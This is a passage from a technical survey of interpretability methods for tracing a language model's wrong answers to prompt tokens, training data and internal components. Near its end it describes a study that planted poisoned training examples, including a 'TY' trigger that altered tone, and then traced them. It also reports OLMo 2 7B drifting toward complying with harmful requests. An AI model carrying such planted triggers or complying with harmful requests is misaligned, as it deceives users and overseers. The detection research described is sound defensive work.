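The last two columns give binding errors as a share of all errors. Karim and colleagues report a range of 65 to 100 percent for the two-key task, but their own results include the 59.8 percent in the table. Gemma's 100 percent is based on about four errors in 800 trials.

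The share of each error type also depends heavily on the filler. When the filler was a single repeated token, most of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on both tasks were gating errors from 256 tokens upwards. In a third task, with one key and many repetitions of a decoy word, the same model ranked the right candidate above the others in 91 percent of trials but answered correctly in only 24 percent, because it usually wrote a token that wasn't one of the candidates. Binding errors therefore dominate when the filler keeps repeating a competitor, but not in long prompts generally.

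Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B to test whether the model still encoded the right value when it made a binding error. In the task with two keys, the probe recovered the right value in 74 percent of these errors with 256 tokens of filler and 39 percent with 512, compared with 2 percent by chance at 256 tokens. In the first-value task, the corresponding recovery rates were 35 and 12 percent. A probe on a middle layer did little better than chance, so the information reached the last position only in the later layers.

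Karim and colleagues describe this information as present but not used, which may be too strong. The final layer's vector goes almost directly into the calculation of the logits, so the right value could have had a high logit that fell just short of the highest. In activation patching on three models, late attention layers tended to help the right value and the last feed-forward layers tended to work against it, which is consistent with this explanation.

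The researchers then repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400 in the task with two keys, and its accuracy rose from 0 to 76.3 percent in the first-value task. With 2,048 tokens of filler, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 0 to 85.3 percent in the task with two keys, but only to 0.3 percent in the first-value task. Karim and colleagues attribute this failure to gating errors. But the right word's score was still an average of 1.35 logits below another candidate's, so binding had not recovered either.

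Restating the assignment puts the answer close to the question, which tests whether distance matters. Because the restatement contains the answer, this method can't fix errors when nobody knows it. The added text might also help because of its format. The researchers designed a control with irrelevant statements in the same format but did not report its results.

The same work includes a way to calculate how much evidence it takes to overcome a bias. Replacing the value in the prompt with the word REDACTED shows how often the model gives the right answer without the evidence. If that probability is q, reaching an accuracy of p requires at least

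p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

nats of information. Going from 0.05 to 0.90 takes about 2.4 nats, slightly more than the 2.25 in the paper. Starting from 0.50 would take only 0.37. A fact that competes with a more recent or more frequent one therefore needs a much stronger signal than a fact without rivals.

All the main tasks are synthetic, and the models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters. In a test with more natural notes and somewhat larger models, restating the facts at a distance of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy from 43 to 60 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82 to 100 percent for Gemma-2-9b-it. Nobody has shown that the same fault explains wrong answers to questions about real documents.

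### Do attention weights explain an answer?

An attention map shows how much weight each token receives, but the tokens with the most weight may not be the cause of the answer. If a model answers " Lyon" and the map shows high weight on a sentence about Lyon, the arithmetic of attention gives two reasons to doubt that the sentence caused the answer.

An attention weight measures how much of a position's value vector enters the head's output, but not how that vector affects the answer. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on another. At full weight, the first token's value vector would add 0.1 to the logit of " Lyon", and the other token's would add 3. The actual contributions are 0.09 and 0.30, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more to the logit. The vector at a position can also contain information about other tokens. In the induction circuit, for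 example, the vector at " Petrova" carries information about " Ana".

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against using attention maps as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that text classifiers often gave almost the same prediction with very different attention weights, and argued that the original weights therefore can't be the reason for the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in different weights afterwards creates a model that training would not have produced. They added that finding a second set of weights that gives the same answer does not show that the first set played no part.

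Both papers predate the current kind of language model. Dangal and Shakya studied the question in models that generate text by changing the attention and checking whether the models' behaviour changed too. They started from the idea that punctuation and words such as "of" and "the" relay information through a sentence. If that happens through attention, more attention on these tokens should improve predictions. They added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens, in every layer and head. With the largest constant, average attention on these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent in relative terms, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B.

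Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. They seemed to get worse in Llama-3.2-3B, though only two runs support that. In OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta, small losses at longer distances cancelled out small gains at short ones. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five, so the change may have been too weak at longer distances to have an effect.

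They conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not determine it. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that extra attention to function words in general does not help. Ye and colleagues raised accuracy by boosting the tokens that the retrieval heads had selected for the current step, so which tokens gain attention seems to matter more than how much attention moves.

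Dangal and Shakya also argue that a steep fall in attention with distance does not predict poor retrieval. They gave models four facts about invented names and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. But Llama's attention also fell more steeply, so this comparison fits the view they reject. The results within each of these two models support their argument better, because retrieval improved with distance while average attention fell. This evidence is still uncertain, because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

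### Detecting errors from attention

Attention can help detect errors even if it does not explain them. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention is from uniform:

D = ln T − H

T is the number of tokens available to the head, and H is the entropy of its weights. With four tokens, equal weights give a D of 0, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a D of 1.22. A simple classifier learned to predict whether an answer was right from each head's average D over the answer. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.95 across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

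Wrong answers had extremely concentrated attention more often than correct ones did, although one might expect a model that lacks a fact to spread its attention widely. Van Dijk suggests that the model may be focusing confidently on misleading tokens. D can't confirm this, because it is the same whether a head concentrates on the evidence, a distractor or an attention sink.

The signal does not identify a faulty component. In Llama-3.2-3B on trivia questions, removing the 50 most informative heads from the classifier's input did not reduce its accuracy, and no head was informative on all four sets of questions. Attention during the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer, so some of the signal probably reflects how hard the question is.

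Attention statistics can also fail to predict errors. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that process audio. The first message in each conversation had a background sound, such as rain, and the researchers asked what the sound had been up to 15 turns later. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 70 percent when the question came immediately afterward to 56 percent in the longest conversations.

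The attention data do not support dilution as an explanation. In the longest conversations, the model attended slightly more to the first message than to the user's other messages, whereas in shorter ones it attended less. Attention was almost equally concentrated in failed and successful trials. Increasing the attention on the first message in 80 failed trials raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, no more than increasing it on a random part of the conversation.

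The model still had information about the sound. A probe on a deep layer identified the sound in 48 percent of the failed trials with the longest conversations, compared with 10 percent by chance. Xiao and colleagues then replaced that layer's vector at the last position with one from a successful trial with the same sound. Accuracy on failed trials rose from 13 to 75 percent. A vector from a trial with a different sound gave only 17 percent.

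Xiao and colleagues conclude that the information reached the deep layers in a form that the rest of the network could not use. The patch shows that the last layers work when they receive a good vector, but it doesn't show what spoiled the original one. Their main attention test changed only the last layer, and earlier heads could already have copied the wrong information by then. Attention to the first message as a whole also can't show whether a head copied its words or the rain.

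## Tracing a wrong token to parts of the prompt

Input attribution divides an output score among the words or sentences of the prompt, giving each a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Attention weights alone cannot show this, so attribution methods account for the whole network, either by changing the prompt and rerunning the model or by working backwards through a single run.

### Why this token and not that one

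The words that get credit for a predicted token depend on which score a researcher divides among them. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". Standard methods usually credit such a prediction to the word just before it, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in -ing, but it favours "crying" and "walking" just as much. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out in the scores, and when they replaced "crying" with "walking" in the comparison, "stop" did.

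An error raises the same kind of question: why " Lyon" and not " Paris"? The score to divide up is therefore the logit margin. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector u, and its logit is the dot product of u with the final hidden vector h at the last position. The margin is then

m = h·u(correct) − h·u(wrong) = h·(u(correct) − u(wrong))

Suppose h is (1, 2, 1), the output vector of " Lyon" is (3, 0, 3) and that of " Paris" is (0, 1, 3). The logits are then 6 for " Lyon" and 5 for " Paris". Subtracting the " Lyon" vector from the " Paris" vector gives (−3, 1, 0), and the dot product of this difference with h is the margin, −1. The third number in h, which might stand for "a city comes next", adds 3 to both logits, so it doesn't affect the margin. The same is true of anything in the prompt that favours both tokens equally.

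Yin and Neubig tested their contrastive scores on sentences in which one word decides the grammar, as "teenagers" does in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified the deciding word better overall than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage was larger when the deciding word was further back.

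### Deleting parts of the prompt

The most direct method, leave-one-out, deletes one part of the prompt and measures the change:

LOO(i) = m(x) − m(x without part i)

If the margin is −1 with the full prompt and 2 without a sentence about Lyon, that sentence scores −3. The score is a measured effect, so researchers often use it to check other methods. This method takes one run per part plus one for the full prompt, so scoring every token of a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,001 runs.

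Deletion fails mainly when parts of the prompt are redundant. If two sentences both call Lyon the capital, deleting either one alone may change nothing, so both score zero even though together they caused the error. *GIM* (2025) describes a similar problem inside attention heads, where softmax redistributes attention when one score changes, which can conceal how much that score mattered. Deletion can also leave text unlike anything the model normally reads, so some researchers hide tokens from attention instead, which keeps the other tokens in their original positions.

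Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, save runs by deleting many sentences at once. They keep or delete each sentence at random, record the probability p that the model now gives its original response, and repeat this n times. They then fit a simple model to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vⱼ is 1 if sentence j was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the weight wⱼ is the sentence's score. The left side maps the probability to an unbounded scale, which suits a linear model better. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, so it can work with fewer runs than there are sentences, provided the response depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to identify two sentences as mainly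 responsible.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sentences that cause a response from the sentences that support it, and an ordinary citation should point to the supporting ones. If a model answers wrongly because it misread a sentence, nothing in the text supports its answer, but deleting that sentence should still change the answer. If the model relied on its training instead of the text, no sentence should score highly as a cause.

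The linear model is also the method's weak point because it adds up separate effects. It cannot represent two sentences that matter only in combination, or two that are each enough on their own. By default, the method explains why the model gave its response, but not why it gave that response instead of the correct one, though the same fit would work for the margin between the two.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces messages back through long conversations with AI agents, used 64 runs for each ContextCite calculation, compared with one for scores based on attention. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with a smaller stand-in model, among other shortcuts, and finds that smaller stand-ins are less faithful to the original.

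In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how many runs are needed under certain conditions. They partially hide tokens by lowering their attention scores, which makes the output a smooth function of how much of each token remains. A backward pass gives the slope for every token at once, and calculations in random directions estimate the curvature and higher-order terms. If those terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs needed for an error of about ε is proportional to √ln(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is. For ε = 0.01 this expression is about 215, but it must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. The terms did seem to shrink fast enough in Llama-3.2-1B, but they tested the method itself only on a small retrieval task.

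All of these methods need probabilities, but some closed models return only text. For these models, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences influenced which response sentences (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*). They describe the result as observational rather than causal.

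### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how quickly the margin changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies it by the embedding xᵢ:

GI(i) = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

Gradient scores take one forward pass and one backward pass for the whole prompt. Their main failure is saturation. Suppose a phrase has strength x and adds x to the margin, up to a limit of 1. At x = 2, a small change in x does not affect the margin, so the gradient and the score are both zero, although removing the phrase would lower the margin by 1.

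Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂m(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct effect of 1. The scores always add up to m(x) − m(x′). According to Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution, the method takes about 50 to 300 passes, and the choice of baseline, such as all zeros, padding tokens or an average embedding, can change the scores dramatically. Most points along the line don't correspond to real text.

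### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the margin at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, its inputs get 6 and 2. In practice a small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. The relevance in each layer should add up to the original score.

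Attention is harder, because a head multiplies two things that both depend on the prompt: the weights A and the values v. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. It can therefore give credit for what a head copied but not for where the head looked. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues presented in 2024, splits the relevance equally. If O(t, p) is component p of a head's output at position t, the weight on position s gets

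R(A(t, s)) = Σₚ A(t, s) v(s, p) / (2 O(t, p)) · R(O(t, p))

and the values get the other half by the same formula, summed over t. A further rule carries the relevance of the weights back through the softmax to the attention scores Z:

R(Z(t, s)) = Z(t, s) · [R(A(t, s)) − A(t, s) Σᵣ R(A(t, r))]

From there it is again split equally, between queries and keys. The whole calculation takes about as long as one backward pass.

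The drawback of this speed is that the relevance scores can depend on details of the calculation that do not affect the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network that calculates (2 × 3) × 4 gives half of the 24 to the last factor, so the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. One that calculates 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one factor to zero removes the full 24. The softmax rule also introduces error because it uses a straight-line approximation around the softmax's current inputs. When several inputs are large and similar, the approximation can miss the large effect of removing one.

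You and colleagues compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an older model that they had trained to classify film reviews:

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

These correlations are low, but leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. You et al. also deleted words cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two effects. On IMDB the gap was 6.36 for AttnLRP, 6.75 for CP-LRP and only 3.14 for leave-one-out. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so deleting one word at a time probably undervalues the words that express it.

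Many methods for scoring prompt tokens work poorly on long prompts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid an invented password in irrelevant text and asked Llama-2-7B for it. For prompts the model answered correctly, they measured the share of each method's total score that fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question. Seven methods, including gradient times input, put more than half of the total on irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts, and several were close to scoring every token equally beyond 2,000 tokens. The measure is harsh because tiny scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up, so a method could rank the password first and still do badly. The tests did not include AttnLRP.

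### Errors on four benchmarks

Most tests of attribution use short or artificial prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to errors that Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. These were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a ban on commas; GAIA2, in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps; MATH, which contains competition problems; and EvalPlus, which tests programming. The GAIA2 failures came from Qwen3-4B and the rest from Qwen3-0.6B.

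| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a clean pair | Average input, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

A clean pair consists of the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. Four large models each proposed the earliest token at which the response went wrong, and people checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 percent. A gap of three tokens matters because attribution at even a neighbouring position explains a different choice.

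Tan and colleagues chose the alternative from the model's ten most probable tokens, taking the highest-ranked one that would lead to a better continuation. If there was none, they consulted a larger Qwen3 model, and as a last resort they chose a token themselves. Substituting the alternative had to bring the response back on course. They also required the margin to be below −1, because rounding alone can shift it by about 0.5.

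In most of the clean cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the scores on the prompt tokens were enough to suggest a reason for the error. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant tokens. Of 20 IFEval cases checked, 70 percent showed only this pattern, 5 percent showed only too much weight on irrelevant tokens, and 25 percent showed both.

These labels involve much judgment. Two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions. After the discussion, they agreed on 83 percent of 24 EvalPlus cases.

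When the prompt scores did not reveal the cause of an error, Tan and colleagues built attribution graphs, which in their version map how relevance flows between hidden vectors from layer to layer. In one IFEval case, Qwen3-0.6B had to "First repeat the request" and then suggest names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request but then wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket, with a margin of −5.25. In the graph, support for the bracket rose from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook support for "First", but support for "First" gained more in layers 18 to 23.

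On MATH, many errors remained unexplained even with the graphs. For example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote 0 instead of 1 after "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4". The model had all the numbers it needed, and no word in the prompt was misleading. The error arose in the calculation, and dividing the margin among the prompt's tokens doesn't show where.

### A ban on commas

One IFEval prompt was a request for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, with the instruction "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where the correct alternative was " and".

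For a model that follows the instruction, the word "commas" should raise the margin, because it is a reason to prefer " and". It did not raise the margin in Qwen3-0.6B. Tan and colleagues then gave the same text to Qwen3-4B, where "commas" clearly supported " and". (They subtract the logits in the opposite order, so their negative scores are positive contributions to the margin.) The smaller model had processed the instruction, but the instruction did not shift its choice toward " and".

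That could mean that the model ignored the word, or that mentioning commas made one more likely. An appendix to the paper slightly supports the second reading. It reports that AttnLRP gave "not allowed" and "commas" high importance in this case, but not whether they made the comma more or less likely. A researcher could settle this by deleting the instruction and checking how the comma's probability changed.

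The same contrast appeared across the IFEval failures. The 1.7B and 4B models corrected most of the 0.6B model's choices, and the contributions of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all shifted towards the correct alternative. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because attribution divides up the margin, so the scores must rise somewhere when the margin rises. The change in the instruction's contribution is more informative. On average, the instruction contributed nothing to the correct choice in the 0.6B model but made a clear contribution in the larger models.

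### What masking two tokens proves

Tan and colleagues tested the scores on 60 failures by masking the tokens that most favoured the wrong choice, one after another, until the wrong token was no longer the most probable. Masking succeeded in every case with AttnLRP and CP-LRP, taking an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens respectively. With a plain gradient method, it took an average of 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7 percent of cases.

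The test shows that the high-scoring tokens affected the model's choice, but any change of token counted as a success, so it does not show that masking them corrected the answer. The study also did not include a comparison with randomly masked tokens. Masking is a poor test of the most common pattern in the study, in which the model gives an instruction too little weight, because removing other words will not increase that weight. Repeating or strengthening the instruction would test that explanation better.

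### The failures left out

Tan and colleagues excluded between 59 and 83 percent of the failures on each benchmark from their analysis. On IFEval and GAIA2, this was mainly because they could not find a single token that would correct the answer, which ruled out 67 and 68 percent of all failures, respectively. On EvalPlus, they excluded 43 percent because nobody could identify a first wrong token.

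These exclusions favour errors in which one token decides the outcome and the model could have finished correctly after a better choice. A model that cannot solve the problem, or that goes wrong gradually over several steps, produces no clean pair. Too little weight on relevant tokens may be much rarer among these failures. If it accounts for 70 percent of the clean IFEval cases, and those cases make up 20.8 percent of all IFEval failures, it could account for anywhere from 15 to 94 percent of the total.

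Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of alternative matters. They tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. But these cases already had a clean pair, so the check doesn't show whether the choice matters for failures without one. The size of the analysed sample is also unclear, because the percentages imply about 145 clean cases across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but an appendix gives a total of 57.

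### Tracing an error to the training data

Sometimes the prompt contains nothing misleading. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with " Lyon", prompt attribution can only attribute the error to those five words, but the cause may be a training document that calls Lyon the capital. Prompt attribution holds the model's weights fixed and measures how much each word affected the output in this run. To trace how the weights came about, training-data attribution holds the prompt fixed and estimates the influence of individual training examples.

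The direct test would be to remove an example and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for every example. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, use a similarity score instead. For each training example and for the faulty answer, they take two vectors from one layer. One is the hidden vector H at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The other is the gradient g at the first token of the response, which indicates how the hidden vector would have to change to produce that response. Joined together, they form a signature, and the influence score is the cosine of the angle between two signatures:

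I(train, test) = cos([H, g] of train, [H, g] of test)

A related score, calculated from the gradients alone, picks out individual tokens within an influential example.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B by planting bad examples in the data for a final round of training. In one test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained the same false fact, such as Na instead of Ag as the symbol for silver, or Korea instead of Canada. The trained models repeated these errors on 78 to 87 percent of related questions. Li and colleagues then used the method to rank the training examples by their influence on a wrong answer. Of the top 100, 88 to 98 percent were planted, compared with 34 to 53 percent for the best rival method in each test. The method did equally well with 250 harmful examples among 5,000, and with 250 examples that taught the model to change its tone whenever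 a prompt began with "TY".

Planted data makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The false examples closely resemble one another and the test questions, so a measure of similarity could find them even if it doesn't measure influence. An error learned in the first and largest stage of training might come from thousands of scattered documents. Li and colleagues also did not remove the flagged examples and retrain, which would have shown whether those examples caused the errors.

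During later training, OLMo 2 7B started to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to identify the training examples responsible. Retraining without those examples significantly reduced the behaviour.

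## Tracing a wrong token to layers, heads and neurons

Prompt attribution can't explain an error that arises in the calculation itself, such as Qwen3-0.6B's wrong digit in a power of 1.0175. To find the part of the network responsible, researchers read the vectors inside it, or change them and see how the output changes. Reading takes less computation and identifies candidates, which researchers can then test by changing the vectors.

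### Reading the vectors

Probes can show where in the network a piece of information becomes readable. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how models with 2 to 9 billion parameters count letters in words. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer to predict the count, and compared results at the last token of the word and the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. If the count is readable at the word but never at the end of the prompt, the attention heads may have failed to carry it there.

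No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. Datta and colleagues therefore consider a control task with random labels unnecessary. However, the probe might still add up the letters itself from information about spelling.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's own last steps, the normalisation and the output matrix W_U, to a vector h from an earlier layer:

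lens(h) = W_U · norm(h)

The result is a logit for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that shows the leading tokens after each attention step and each feed-forward step. If " Paris" leads before a feed-forward step and " Lyon" leads after it, the search narrows to that step.

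The logit lens can only read information that is already in the form the output matrix expects. Early layers often use other forms, so the lens may show meaningless tokens there even if the vector contains the answer. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first applies a learned correction for each layer:

tuned(h) = W_U · norm(A h + b)

The matrix A and the vector b are trained to bring the result close to the model's final probabilities on ordinary text, which makes early layers easier to read. But the correction may learn to predict what later layers usually do, so if " Lyon" appears in the tuned lens at layer 10, a later layer could still be producing it.

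### Adding up contributions to the margin

Direct logit attribution splits the final vector of a single run into the embedding and each component's output. If component c adds the vector o(c) at the last position, its contribution to the logit margin is

o(c) · (u(correct) − u(wrong))

where u is again a token's output vector. Researchers keep the scale of the normalisation fixed at its value from the actual run, so that the contributions add up to the margin. Suppose that in the fictional " Lyon" example only three components make a difference:

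| Component | Contribution | Margin so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head in layer 12 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Feed-forward layer 15 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Feed-forward layer 27 | −3.5 | −1.0 |

The sum is 2.0 + 0.5 − 3.5 = −1.0, so feed-forward layer 27 is the likely cause of the wrong answer. The last column is roughly what the logit lens would show. After layer 15, the odds were about 12 to 1 in favour of " Paris".

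The same arithmetic works for single neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. If a neuron in layer 27 has an activation of 4 and its vector changes the margin by −0.6 per unit, it accounts for −2.4 of the −3.5. Multiplying a neuron's vector by the whole output matrix also shows which tokens it promotes and suppresses. Tufanov and colleagues describe a feed-forward layer in the small model OPT-125M that promoted numbers above 32 when the text mentioned a war that began in 1732. Those numbers would give the war an end date later than its start.

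A component can make a large negative contribution without being faulty. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that late feed-forward layers tend to push down whichever token is currently the most probable. Layer 27 might therefore also lower the margin on questions that the model gets right, and a researcher should compare its contribution on those questions before blaming it. The component may also be passing on an earlier mistake. If an earlier head copied " Lyon" from the wrong sentence and layer 27 merely strengthened it, direct attribution attributes the error to layer 27, because the method counts only what each component adds to the final vector and ignores how that component influences later ones.

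### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether a component caused the error by removing its output and running the rest of the network again. If removing layer 27 raises the margin from −1.0 to about 2.5, the layer was a cause of the error on this prompt. Testing every head takes one run per head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Paul Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference.

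Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. The normal output may be far from zero, so later layers can receive a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the output with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output from a different prompt.

Ablation can understate a component's importance because later components sometimes compensate for its removal. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* describes how removing a whole attention layer causes another to do more. Self-repair also occurs between individual heads. For example, GPT-2 small should continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with " Mary", and certain "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When researchers removed one of these heads, a normally inactive backup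 head did the copying instead.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. Without self-repair, the two would be equal. For many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, an open research model, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, though the repair was incomplete.

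*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that *The Hydra Effect* measured compensation of about 70 percent, meaning that the rest of the model made up for about 70 percent of the effect of a removed component. At that rate, removing a head that contributes +2.0 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.6, so the head would look less than a third as important as it is.

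Self-repair can also hide a cause of an error, just as redundant sentences can in leave-one-out. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance then depends on which other components are present. Two checks are to compare the ablation result with the head's direct contribution and to remove several suspected components together.

### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything a component does, including work that has nothing to do with the error. Activation patching changes only what differs between two prompts. It takes three runs:

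1. A clean run on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving the internal vectors.
2. A corrupted run on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. A patched run on the corrupted prompt, with one internal vector replaced by the saved one.

If the patched run answers " Paris", the patched-in vector carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer. Repeating the patched run for every component shows where that information affects the answer.

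The restoration score measures how much of the gap between the two original runs the patch closes:

R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit margin, here the logit of " Paris" minus that of " Rome". Suppose this margin is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. A negative score means the patch moved the margin further from the clean value.

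The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted margins are close, because it divides by their difference. If the clean margin is 0.1 and the corrupted margin is 0, a patch that raises the margin to 0.5 scores 5. Datta and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the clean margin was positive and at least 0.5 above the corrupted one. They also weighted each score by its own size when averaging, so that many near-zero scores would not hide a strong effect. This average can mislead because it reflects little of how often the effect occurs. Scores of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 have a weighted average of 0.8 but an ordinary mean of 0.2.

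Two patches always score 1. Patching the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer does so because it replaces everything from which the model computes the logits, and patching the changed words before the first layer does so because it turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. Patches between these two points are more informative because they show which positions and layers carry the effect of the changed words to the answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2026) traced this path in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters that were reading Python code with misleading names or comments. In early layers, patches worked at the changed word or piece of code. In middle layers, they worked at a few tokens between the change and the end of the prompt, and in late layers, at the end of the prompt.

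A patch needs controls, like any edit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches the same heads with vectors from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. The other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the suspected group. The study attributes the real patch's effect to the suspected heads only if that patch outperforms both controls.

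### Paths and shortcuts

Patching a component normally affects everything after it. Path patching passes the new vector to a single later component and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Suppose head A affects the answer and a later head B uses A's output. A might work entirely through B, or it might write to the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching distinguishes them because A affects the output directly only in the second.

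Path patching can distinguish the component that introduced the wrong token " Lyon" from one that passed it on. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then moving to smaller components, and using path patching last because there are many more paths than components.

Even ordinary patching is slow when the answer is long. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes patching three kinds of component in every layer of four models, on 215 cases with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. On one GPU, this took a few hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and up to about a day for each of the others.

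Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once from the gradient of the margin with respect to each component's activation a:

patched − corrupted ≈ (a(clean) − a(corrupted)) · ∂m/∂a

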